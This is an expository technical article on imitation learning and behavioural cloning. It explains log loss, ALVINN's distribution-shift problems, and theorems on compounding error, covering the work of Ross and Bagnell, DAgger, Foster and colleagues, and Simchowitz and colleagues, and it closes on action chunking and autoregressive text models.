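# Imitation Learning and the Reliability of Imitated Human Behaviour Under Distribution Shift

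## What it means to train a model to imitate a person

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns a task from recordings of someone performing it. Engineers have used it to steer cars, fly helicopters, control robots and generate text. It differs from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the usual reason for choosing imitation, which is that a person can often easily show the right behaviour, such as how to grasp an object, while a reward that would lead a robot to do the same is hard to write.

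The demonstrator is the person whose behaviour the model is trained to imitate, and the trained model is the imitator. The demonstrator can also be software that the designers trust. Santana's *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which a person controls a robot or simulated character with a joystick or keyboard, and a program records the situation and the person's chosen action at every step.

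A policy is a rule, written π(a | s), that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. The demonstrator has a policy too, in the sense that one could in principle list how often the person would do each thing in each situation. Nobody has that list, and the recordings are only samples from the person's policy. The horizon, T, is the number of successive actions in one run. It can be large even for a short task. For example, a controller that picks a steering direction 25 times a second makes 2,250 choices in a minute and a half.

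### Behavioural cloning and log loss

Behavioural cloning is the simplest and most widely used way to train an imitator. It treats the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation as the correct answer and trains the model to predict it. A common measure of fit is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that action. The loss is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

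Take a driver at a gentle bend who has three possible actions. Over many visits the driver holds straight on 80% of them, turns left on 20% and never turns right. An imitator has learned slightly different probabilities:

| Action | Demonstrator's probability | Imitator's probability | Log loss if the demonstrator takes this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.357 |
| Left | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.609 |
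| Right | 0 | 0.10 | 2.303 (never arises) |

The imitator's average log loss at this bend is 0.80 × 0.357 + 0.20 × 1.609 = 0.607. Even a perfect copy would score 0.500, because the driver does not always do the same thing. The remaining 0.107 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula is KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)], summed over the actions, where p is the demonstrator's probabilities and q is the imitator's. Training cannot change the driver's variability, so any reduction in log loss reduces this divergence by the same amount.

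The divergence depends on which distribution comes first. If p and q change places, the right turn contributes 0.10 × ln(0.10/0), and the sum is infinite. An imitator can therefore have a modest log loss even if it turns right one time in ten where the driver never would. The penalty is unlimited only when the imitator gives zero probability to something the driver does, which is a problem if the action the person never takes is the dangerous one.

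Guarantees about behavioural cloning usually depend on realisability, the assumption that the demonstrator's true policy is among those the model can represent. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this assumption can fail. The demonstrator may act on the whole history while the model receives only the current observation, the demonstrator may have information that the model lacks, or the model may be too small to represent the behaviour. Taken literally, the assumption is almost certainly false for a human demonstrator, and the size of the resulting error can depend on the horizon.

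### Words as actions

Training a language model to predict human-written text is behavioural cloning in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. In Rohatgi and colleagues' formal account, the next situation is the old text with the new token added at the end.

Suppose a person wrote "The kettle is boiling", and the model, given the first three words, assigned "boiling" a probability of 0.20. Its log loss at that step is 1.609, the same as for the left turn above. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the losses add up to the negative logarithm of the text's probability. Training minimises this sum, so it selects the model that gives the human writing the highest probability. The horizon is the length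 of the text in tokens.

The demonstrations usually come from many people. A model trained on internet text learns a policy that blends the behaviour of everyone who wrote it. It imitates a particular person only to the extent that the text it is given points to that person, or that further training uses a narrower set of examples. Companies commonly then train such models with rewards, after which they are no longer purely imitators.

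During training, the model only continues text written by people. In use, its own earlier tokens make up a growing share of the text it continues, and one odd word near the start can lead to a text unlike any in the training set. Rohatgi and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that slowly drifts off the road.

### ALVINN

Researchers encountered this problem in driving in the late 1980s. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* (1988), learned from 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road, rather than by imitating a driver. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on real images taken while a person drove, but he foresaw that examples of accurate driving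 would not be enough, because the network would also need to be shown how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake.

About two years later, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described a network that did learn from a person. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through five intermediate units and chose among 30 steering directions. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while the network learned to predict the person's current steering direction from the latest image.

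A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the camera never recorded the view from anywhere else. Once in control, the network would occasionally stray a little and receive an image unlike any in its training set, which had no examples of how to steer back to the middle.

To supply the missing views, Pomerleau's software made 14 extra copies of each camera image, shifted by up to 1.25 metres to either side and rotated by up to 6 degrees, so that the van appeared to be in the wrong place or pointing the wrong way. It gave each copy the steering direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. The original and its copies then replaced 15 older images in a working set of 200. The software chose which images to discard by similarity of steering direction, so that a long straight stretch would not crowd out what the network had learned about curves.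 After about 50 rounds, the network could drive by itself, in some settings for up to half a mile, and at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

This worked because Pomerleau could calculate the correct steering direction. Nobody had steered from the edge of the road, but a geometrical rule gave a credible estimate of what the driver would have done there. No comparable rule exists for what a person would have said in a conversation that has become strange, so designers who want such examples generally have to go back and ask people.

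### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an imitator meets in use and those in its training examples. ALVINN's off-centre views are a case of self-induced shift, in which the imitator's own earlier actions cause the unfamiliar situations. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this phenomenon for machine learning in general in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their example is content recommendation software, which can change its own audience by displaying items that alter users' tastes or drive some users away. In an imitator, self-induced shift can produce compounding error, where early mistakes lead to situations in which further mistakes are more likely. Theorists have derived bounds on how fast this error can grow.

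Self-induced shift is easy to miss in testing. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury et al., 2021) discusses imitators that receive the previous action as part of their input. These imitators often predict well on recordings not used in training but perform far worse when they act. People steer smoothly, so in a recording the previous action strongly predicts the next one, and the model learns to rely on it. Once the imitator is in control, the previous action is its own and includes any error it made.

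External shift comes from a change in the world, the task or the users. Pomerleau's clearest example was a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network had no trouble learning to drive it in one direction, but swerved from side to side in the other. Pomerleau examined the network's internal connections and found that it had only weak detectors for the road, whose edges were indistinct, and relied heavily on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. Following the road and keeping the ditch on the right had required the same steering on the training drive, so nothing in the examples favoured one over the other.

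The shifted images did not prevent this, because every one of them still showed the ditch on the right. Pomerleau advised exposing the network to a wider variety of roads, but that helps only with changes somebody has thought of. The two kinds of shift can also compound each other. An unfamiliar road makes the first errors more likely, and those errors move the van into unfamiliar positions.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts external changes by the part of the problem that changes, and illustrates each in a small grid world. The agent may start from a different side, obstacles that used to stand still may move, or the agent's view may be displaced by one cell. The taxonomy also includes changes of reward. An imitator never receives a reward, so it carries on as before, while the person, whose aims have changed,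 would now act differently. A robot's body can also change. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a motion one arm can make may be impossible for another.

### The question posed in 2016

The idea that imitating a person might make powerful AI safer led to a more exacting problem, which *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) calls "robust human imitation". Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep highly capable AI systems under control. They imagined a system A that receives a question x in ordinary language and must produce an answer y of the sort a particular person would give. A has a large set of questions which that person has already answered, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). The problem is how to train A with a statistical guarantee that it will eventually, and robustly,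 give good answers.

They had in mind a strict guarantee, such as that the system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. A low average log loss does not guarantee this, because an imitator can match the person on 999 questions in a thousand and fail badly on the one that matters. Even a guarantee of faithful imitation would only ensure answers as good as the person's, since a faithful imitator repeats the person's errors.

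Any such guarantee needs assumptions about future questions. Taylor and colleagues, discussing the related problem of how a system can recognise cases that its training leaves ambiguous, called it far too strong to assume in general that later cases resemble the training cases. They also pointed out that a system's own behaviour can change which cases it encounters. Realisability is also hard to assume, because it requires the true state of affairs to be among the learner's hypotheses. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI talk on the same research programme, concedes that it will not be, since the hypotheses have to fit inside the learner.

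The 2016 proposal offered possible approaches but no solution. One approach was to train A against a second system, B, which tries to tell A's answers from the person's. But if B can check grammar and not content, A will learn only to be grammatical. Taylor and colleagues were also unsure whether imitation could extend to work as hard as designing a new jet engine. A system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than the engineering.

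A model trained by imitation reproduces what a person does. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates a reward that the person seems to be pursuing and trains a system to pursue it. Taylor and colleagues doubted that inverse reinforcement learning would scale safely, because it assumes that people optimise a reward, but people are often irrational or ill-informed.

Researchers have proposed three uses for a model that imitates a person. It can act in the person's place, aiming to do what a trusted human would have done given some time to think. It can judge in the person's place, by predicting which of another system's actions the person would approve of. It can also serve as a standard for another system, which designers train for reward and penalise, often by a KL divergence, for departing from what the imitator would probably do. Each use exposes the imitator to a different source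 of unfamiliar situations. When it acts, its own mistakes can lead to them. When it judges, the other system may produce actions unlike any the person ever assessed. When it is the standard, the other system's pursuit of reward can lead to them.

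## Theorems on how imitation errors grow over time

Researchers can use recordings of a demonstrator to measure how often an imitator would choose differently in the situations the demonstrator met. Theorists have proved a series of results that relate this error rate to how badly the imitator will do over a whole run in which it acts by itself, which cannot be measured directly from the recordings. Depending on the assumptions, the damage from a small error rate can stay constant as runs get longer, or grow linearly, quadratically or exponentially.

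### The quadratic bound

Most later work starts from a bound that Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved. Take a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of a run under policy π, π* for the demonstrator's policy and π̂ for the imitator's. Let e be the probability that the imitator picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator meets. Then

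J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²e.

To see why, suppose that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the demonstrator and imitator start in the same situation and face the same random events, so that they stay together until the first step at which they choose differently. Let e₁, …, e_T be the probabilities of disagreement at each step, again on the demonstrator's situations, which add up to Te. Until the first disagreement, the imitator is still in the demonstrator's situations, so the probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most e_t, and the probability that they disagree at all is at most Te. After that, the imitator may be in situations that its training never covered, where its accuracy could be anything. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1 more than it would have cost the demonstrator. At most T steps remain, so the expected extra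 cost is at most T × Te = T²e.

How close a task comes to this worst case depends on how quickly the imitator recovers from a mistake. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability e = 0.001 at each step. If it never recovers, every step from the first mistake onward is bad, so step t is bad with probability 1 − (1 − e)^t. Summing over all T steps gives T − (1 − e)[1 − (1 − e)^T]/e expected bad steps. If the imitator recovers from each mistake immediately, the expected number is only Te.

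| Steps in the run (T) | Expected bad steps if the imitator never recovers | Expected bad steps if it recovers at once | Upper bound T²e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 10 | 100,000 |

In all of these cases the imitator agrees with the demonstrator in 99.9% of recorded situations, so a test on recordings could not distinguish an imitator that fails on 368 steps in a thousand from one that fails on a single step. For short runs the bound is about twice the true figure, because the first mistake falls on average halfway through the run. For very long runs the bound exceeds the number of steps and is uninformative. At this error rate, a controller that makes 2,250 steering choices in a minute and a half would finish without a mistake only about one time in ten.

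No better proof could remove the quadratic growth, because it occurs in a known example. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites the example, which Kääriäinen gave in 2006. A model learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, with error rate e, and must then work from its own previous output. Over T steps, its expected number of mistakes is T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)]/(4e) + 1/2. The formula describes a sequence in which one slip makes the predictions wrong until another slip happens to make them right again. With e = 0.001, it gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000. Even with these accidental recoveries, the number of mistakes grows quadratically at first, and in a long enough run about half the predictions are wrong.

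### Recovery and DAgger

Ross and colleagues expressed the possibility of recovery as a number, u. It is the most extra cost, over the rest of the run, that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Let e′ be the imitator's error rate on the situations it meets when it acts by itself. Then

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTe′.

The proof replaces the demonstrator with the imitator one step at a time. For each t, it compares a run in which the imitator takes the first t − 1 steps and the demonstrator takes the rest with a run in which the imitator takes the first t steps. The runs differ only in who chooses at step t. If the imitator and demonstrator would choose differently there, the change adds at most u to the total loss; otherwise it adds nothing. Summing over all T steps bounds the extra loss by uTe′.

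A driver on a wide, empty road can correct a small steering error within a few steps, so u stays about the same however long the run is. On a cliff road, one wrong turn can ruin every step that follows, so u can be as large as T, and the bound is then as weak as the quadratic one.

e′ depends on situations that arise only from the imitator's own behaviour, so nobody can collect them before the imitator exists. Ross and Bagnell had proposed two ways around this problem in 2010. In forward training, the designers train a separate policy for each time step, in order, on the situations that the earlier policies lead to. This requires T policies, and none can be used until all are trained. Their other algorithm, SMILe, starts with the demonstrator in control and gradually mixes in learned policies, but its guarantee needs a number of rounds of order T² log T, and some of the policies in the final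 mixture are worse than others.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, produces a single policy. It works as follows.

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the designers train an imitator on the recordings.
2. The imitator takes control for a number of runs. Optionally, the demonstrator's choice replaces the imitator's at a random fraction of steps, and this fraction shrinks towards zero over the rounds. It keeps early, poor imitators from spending their runs in situations that a better one would never meet.
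3. The demonstrator states what he or she would have done in every situation visited, whoever was in control at the time.
4. The designers add these answers to all the earlier examples and train a new imitator on the whole collection.
5. After N rounds of steps 2 to 4, they keep whichever imitator did best in validation.

The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning, which studies predictors that must choose a rule before they see the next batch of data. In each round, DAgger chooses the policy that best fits all the data so far. If the loss is bounded and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), DAgger's average loss over the rounds approaches e_N, the average loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues show that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one policy in the sequence has an error rate of at most e_N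 plus a term of order 1/T in the situations it encounters when it acts. Substituting this error rate into the recovery bound gives an extra cost of about uTe_N plus a term of order u. This extra cost grows linearly with T if u does not grow with T.

DAgger requires the demonstrator to be available throughout training and to label every situation the imitator visits, including ones the demonstrator would never have got into. At T = 1,000, a thousand rounds of one run each require a million labels. The theorem also assumes that what people say they would do while the imitator is in control matches what they would do if they were in control themselves. The imitator also acts on its mistakes during training, which was acceptable in the video games that Ross and colleagues used but is less acceptable for a car on a road.

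The guarantee is also relative to e_N, which can be large. The data include situations that poor early imitators reached, and if no policy the model can represent matches the demonstrator's answers in those situations, more rounds will not help.

### Log loss and whole runs

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate as given. In 2024 Foster and colleagues instead asked how large the error will be after a model has trained on n recorded runs. Their answer, for training with log loss under realisability, is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

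D²(P̂, P*) ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

P* is the probability distribution over runs when the demonstrator acts, where a run is the complete sequence of situations and actions. P̂ is the same distribution when the imitator acts. Π is the set of policies the model can represent, and |Π| is their number. δ is the probability that the recordings are so unrepresentative that the bound fails. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum over all possible runs of (√P̂ − √P*)². It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no run in common. The horizon T does not appear in the bound.

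Log loss has this effect because, as with text, minimising its sum over the recorded actions maximises their joint probability. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its actions and the probabilities of the world's responses to them. The response probabilities are the same for every policy, so minimising log loss selects the policy under which the recorded runs as a whole are most probable. The standard statistics of maximum likelihood then apply, with each run as one data point. Foster and colleagues showed that squared error and a plain count of disagreements have worse dependence on the horizon, even under realisability.

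The distance between runs limits how much worse the imitator can do. Let R be the largest total reward a run can earn, with 0 the smallest. Up to constant factors, the imitator's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

- R × 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n, if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation (a deterministic demonstrator);
- R × √(2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n), if the demonstrator's choices vary (a stochastic demonstrator).

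The proof is short when the demonstrator is deterministic. For a given run by the demonstrator, let w be the probability that the imitator would have made all the same choices. The average of 1 − w over such runs is the probability that the imitator departs from the demonstrator at any point. The squared Hellinger distance, D², is the average of 2(1 − √w) over the same runs. Since 1 − w = (1 − √w)(1 + √w), which is at most 2(1 − √w), the probability of any departure is at most D². A departure lowers the total reward by at most R, so the expected loss is at most R·D².

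Learning from a stochastic demonstrator is slower because a single action no longer rules out a candidate policy. If a driver always turns left at a junction, one recorded left turn eliminates every policy that always goes right. But it takes thousands of visits to distinguish a driver who turns left half the time from one who does so 51% of the time. If the model can represent a million policies, δ is 0.05 and there are 1,000 recorded runs, the bound on D² is 0.034. When the demonstrator is deterministic, the imitator departs from its choices in at most 3.4% of runs, regardless of their length. When the demonstrator is stochastic, the shortfall can be up to 18% of R, and halving it takes four times as many runs.

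This is consistent with the 2010 result, because Ross and Bagnell held e fixed while T grew. The chance that a run contains any departure can then rise to Te, and a departure can reduce the total reward by up to T, so the shortfall can reach T²e. Foster and colleagues instead bound that chance directly by a number ρ whose formula does not include T. If a run seldom contains more than one departure, e can be at most about ρ/T, which shrinks as runs get longer because longer runs contain more labelled actions to learn from. If departures cluster in a few runs, e can be as large as ρ, but T²e then greatly overstates the shortfall because few runs go wrong. When each step can earn up to 1, R is T and the shortfall is at most Tρ, so plain behavioural cloning already achieves the linear growth that DAgger was designed for, as long as realisability holds. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the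 job, R is 1 and the bound does not grow with T.

However, ln|Π| can be very large. A neural network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^32,000,000 settings, and the natural logarithm of that is about 22 million. With this count, the bound is uninformative until there are tens of millions of recorded runs. Counting nearly identical policies as one can give a much smaller figure. The bound can also depend on the horizon T through ln|Π|, which grows in proportion to T if the model uses a separate rule for each time step, with nothing shared between them.

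People also slip, and the error bound depends on whether the imitator should reproduce their slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies demonstrators whose feedback is noisy, so that at each step another action replaces the intended one with probability η. Foster and colleagues' bound still applies if the aim is to imitate the person, slips included, but recovering the intended policy multiplies the error bound by 1/(1 − η)^(T+2). With slips on 1% of steps, this factor is about 2.8 for 100 steps and about 24,000 for 1,000. The paper proves that no method working only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. At that slip rate, only about one in 23,000 recorded runs of 1,000 steps is free of slips, so the recordings contain very little evidence of what the person would do late in a flawless run. As a remedy, the paper argues for on-policy distillation,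 in which, as in DAgger, the expert gives feedback on runs that the learner has produced.

### When the model cannot represent the demonstrator

Without realisability, the horizon-free guarantee fails. Suppose a model can represent only two policies, A and B, for a 1,000-step task with a deterministic demonstrator. A matches the demonstrator in 999 out of 1,000 runs, but in the remaining run it gives the demonstrator's action a probability of only 0.5 at every step. B matches the demonstrator except at one step that occurs in every run, where it gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.51.

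A's average log loss per run is 0.001 × 1,000 × ln 2 = 0.693, and B's is −ln 0.51 = 0.673. With enough data, training on log loss therefore selects B, which departs from the demonstrator in 49% of runs, over A, which departs in 0.1%. This happens because log loss counts each of A's rare bad runs 1,000 times, once per step, although a run can depart from the demonstrator only once.

Rohatgi and colleagues analyse this effect in general. They look for guarantees of the form

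D²(P̂, P*) ≤ C × (the smallest D² of any policy in Π) + (an error that vanishes as n grows).

The factor C measures how much worse the selected policy can be than the best available one. For log loss, C provably grows in proportion to T and with the logarithm of W, the largest ratio of the demonstrator's probability for an action to the model's. In the example, W is 2. If the model gives zero probability to something the demonstrator occasionally does, W is infinite, and minimizing log loss can rule out a nearly perfect policy because of that omission. The shortfall in reward depends on the distance rather than its square, so it grows with the square root of T.

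Rohatgi and colleagues also show that the ρ-estimator, a procedure from the statistics literature, avoids this by keeping C constant for every horizon. It compares candidate policies on whole runs and limits how much any one run can count. But it has to search over pairs of policies at once, which is impractical for large models. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including some interactive methods such as forward training, has a C at least proportional to T on some problems, however many recordings it uses. The problems in the proof, though, have an extremely small mismatch to begin with, 2^(−T). The researchers also show that, for a simple class of language models and under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can do much better. When there are only two possible tokens, extra computation can reduce C by any chosen constant factor, but C still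 grows with T.

A practical way to deal with very large W is to mix a little of the demonstrator's own probability for each action into the model's before computing the loss. This works when a smaller model is learning to copy a larger one, because the larger model can supply those probabilities, but it doesn't work with a human demonstrator, who can't supply them.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a mismatch between model and expert is a more basic cause of compounding error than a shortage of data. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examines learners that lack some of the information the expert has. Behavioural cloning's loss of performance depended strongly on the horizon, and DAgger's depended on it less, probably because the expert could recover from mistakes. On similar tasks, Foster and colleagues had earlier found little dependence on the horizon when the model could represent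 the expert. No model represents a human demonstrator's policy exactly, so the relevant bounds for imitating humans are those that include misspecification.

### Continuous actions

All the results so far treat an action as one item from a list, such as a token or one of ALVINN's 30 steering directions. A command to a robot's motor is usually a real number, and an imitator will almost never reproduce it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows how this affects the earlier theorems. A learner given n exact examples of a function with limited slope can predict the function to within about 1/n, but it has zero probability of matching it exactly. So e in the quadratic bound is 1, and the bound is useless. The Hellinger bound also fails, because two deterministic policies whose outputs always differ slightly have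 no runs in common, which puts D² at its maximum of 2.

The natural alternative is to measure how far the imitator's action is from the demonstrator's, and to hope that small distances stay small. One might expect them to in a stable system, where disturbances die away. Write x_t for the state of the system at step t, u_t for the action and f for the rule that gives the next state, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). Simchowitz and colleagues use a very strong form of stability. There must be constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that any two runs, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′, satisfy

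‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σ_k Cρ^(t−k) ‖u_k − u′_k‖, summed over k from 1 to t.

The effect of a different starting point or action must shrink by at least the factor ρ at every step, both in the system by itself and in the system with the demonstrator in control.

Even then, error can grow exponentially. The theorem concerns "simple" imitators, whose action is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added random noise that does not depend on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues construct families of problems in which a learner can reduce its average error on the demonstrator's situations to ε_n, which shrinks as the number of recordings grows. Yet for any algorithm that returns a simple policy, some problem in the family has an expected extra cost over T steps of at least a constant times 1.05^T × ε_n, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.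 The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The result holds however the algorithm uses the recordings, even if it knows the costs.

The reason is that the learner does not know f, and a policy that stabilises one system can destabilise another. For example, suppose a trolley on a rail is x millimetres from where it should be and, left alone, drifts back by 10% of that distance at each step. In one version, a command u moves the trolley by u, so x becomes 0.9x + u, and a demonstrator who applies u = −0.5x brings it back faster, to 0.4x. In the other version, the wiring is reversed, so x becomes 0.9x − u, and the demonstrator applies u = +0.5x to get the same result. Either policy, used on the other trolley, turns x into 1.4x at each step, so a deviation of one millimetre grows to 84 centimetres in 20 steps.

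If the demonstrator never lets the trolley leave its place, the learner cannot tell from the recordings which way the wiring runs. In this small example, the learner could safely do nothing. The construction in the proof has more dimensions, and a learner that did nothing there would make large errors even on the recordings. In a simulation of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that random commands, or no commands, gave larger errors at first but eventually did better than every policy learned from the demonstrations.

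There are several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Knowing f would let the learner consider only policies that stabilise it. This particular construction does not necessarily apply to a policy that is not simple, such as one that depends on more than the current state. If the demonstrations spread widely enough over the possible states, even plain behavioural cloning is safe from exponential error growth. But if the system is unstable when left alone, no algorithm or type of policy can avoid exponential growth in the worst case with only ordinary demonstrations.

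Rounding actions to a fixed list, so that the discrete theorems apply again, does not fully solve the problem either. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the rounding error can itself compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that algorithms that learn each step's rule only from data up to that step cannot, in general, achieve an error below order T times the sum of the statistical error and the rounding error. More recordings reduce the statistical error but not the rounding error. Language models avoid the problem because text is already discrete.

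### Chunks of actions and added noise

Robot engineers commonly train a policy to predict a sequence of actions and carry out several of them before taking a new observation, a practice called action chunking. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking removes the exponential growth in imitation error when the system is stable by itself.

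In the trolley example, suppose the imitator has learned u = −0.5x and the wiring is reversed. It plans ℓ commands at a time without observing the trolley in between, on the mistaken belief that each will shrink the deviation to 0.4 of its size. The planned commands are −0.5x, −0.2x, −0.08x and so on. Each pushes the trolley the wrong way, but they quickly become tiny, and the trolley drifts back by itself. After ℓ steps the deviation is (2 × 0.9^ℓ − 0.4^ℓ)x. This is 1.4x for ℓ = 1, as before, but 0.95x for ℓ = 7 and 0.70x for ℓ = 10. With chunks of ten, the imitator is just as wrong about the trolley, but its responses to its own errors no longer amplify them. A deviation of one millimetre shrinks to half a millimetre after 20 steps, whereas the step-by-step policy would increase it to 84 centimetres.

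Zhang and colleagues prove the general version. If the chunk is long enough, the total squared deviation from the demonstrator's run is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not depend on T. The chunk must be longer than 1/ln(1/ρ) times the logarithm of a quantity that depends on the stability constant C and on how sharply the policy reacts to changes in state. This length is usually modest. The imitator must carry out the whole chunk, since predicting ten actions but executing only the first before observing again gives no protection. The theorem also assumes that the chunk is what a stable policy would do in some stable imagined system, which ordinary training does not enforce.

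For systems that are unstable when left alone, carrying out actions without observation is dangerous, and the demonstrations themselves have to change. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple method in which a device adds random noise to the demonstrator's actions as the system carries them out. This happens in some of the recorded runs, and the recording keeps the action the demonstrator intended. The demonstrator has to correct the resulting deviations, so the data show how to recover. Pomerleau's shifted camera images had the same purpose, but a geometrical rule supplied the corrections instead of the demonstrator.

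If half the runs are noisy and half are clean, and the dynamics and policies are smooth, the squared deviation is at most of order T/σ² times the squared error on the mixed demonstrations, where σ is the size of the noise. This bound grows linearly with T instead of exponentially. The noise only has to be small enough for the system to behave almost linearly around the demonstrator's path. The clean runs are necessary because noise in a nonlinear system shifts the average run slightly off the demonstrator's usual course, and an imitator trained only on noisy runs can inherit that shift.

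Random noise works even when nobody knows in advance which errors are dangerous. It pushes the system furthest in the directions where the system magnifies errors most, so the demonstrations contain the most examples of recovery in those directions. For systems of this kind, one round of suitably disturbed demonstrations is therefore enough to prevent exponential error growth, without DAgger's repeated rounds of labelling. The demonstrator must, however, be able to recover from the noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random noise may be undesirable in very delicate manipulation, and that some controllers do not satisfy the smoothness assumption. Their results on simulated robots broadly matched the theory. Chunking helped in a stable tool-handling task but badly hurt performance in an unstable running task.

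### What the theorems assume about the world

All of these guarantees compare the imitator with the demonstrator in the same world. In Ross and Bagnell's setting, the imitator's run differs from the demonstrator's only because of the imitator's choices. Foster and colleagues' proof drops the world's responses from the calculation because they are the same for every policy, and its conclusion applies to new runs in that same world. Simchowitz and colleagues assume the learner doesn't know f, but f and the distribution of starting states stay the same between recording the demonstrations and using the imitator. The theorems therefore cover self-induced shift but not external shift.

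On Pomerleau's dirt road, a policy that follows the road and one that keeps the ditch on its right have the same log loss when driving in the training direction, and the Hellinger distance between their runs is zero. Foster and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds in full for both, but it does not limit how differently they steer on the way back.

For a deterministic demonstrator, the damage from a milder change is easy to bound. If no kind of run is more than B times as frequent among the demonstrator's runs in the new conditions as it was in the recordings, the imitator's probability of departing from the demonstrator is at most B times what it was. In the earlier example, with a million policies and 1,000 recordings, that probability was at most 3.4%. If a kind of run that made up 1% of the recordings becomes the only kind in use, B is 100 and the bound is 340%, which is uninformative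 because a probability can't exceed 100%. If the new conditions produce runs that could never have occurred during recording, B is infinite.

If the system with the imitator in control is stable in Simchowitz and colleagues' sense, the effect of a brief disturbance that acts like an unwanted command, such as a gust of wind, fades. A lasting change in how the system responds to commands is a change in f, and the stability assumption may then no longer hold.

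DAgger's labels also come from the environment in which the imitator trained. If the environment changes, the designers can run DAgger again, but only if the demonstrator is still available. Somebody also has to notice the change, because the algorithm doesn't test for it.

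## Theory of imitating long and varied outputs from few examples

ALVINN chose among 30 steering directions, so its training set could include every possible action many times. A person who writes 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 picks one of about 10^470 possible texts (50,000^100). Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only 20 words made sense at each point, about 10^130 texts would remain. A training set of ten trillion words contains at most 10^13 different passages of that length, so it lacks almost every passage an imitator will need to write.

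The log-loss bound of Foster and colleagues depends on the number of recordings and the number of policies the model can represent, but not on the number of possible outputs. An imitator can therefore learn from a tiny sample of the possible texts, as long as the set of policies it can represent is fairly small and includes the person's.

### One word at a time

A generative model learns a probability distribution over outputs and can sample new ones from it. Most generative models for text are autoregressive: they produce one word at a time, each given the words before it. The probability of the whole text is exactly the product of these words' probabilities, by the chain rule of probability, and each choice is among only 50,000 words. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that any model of this kind can either predict text or generate it,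 though the two uses have different requirements. For example, it is helpful for a phone keyboard to offer "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that writes that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday has probably made it up.

The chain rule alone does not reduce the amount to be learned. Ten words into a text there are about 10^47 possible contexts, and no data set is large enough to estimate next-word probabilities separately for each. Models reduce the amount to be learned by using the same parameters in many contexts. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, did this crudely by predicting each word from only the previous two.

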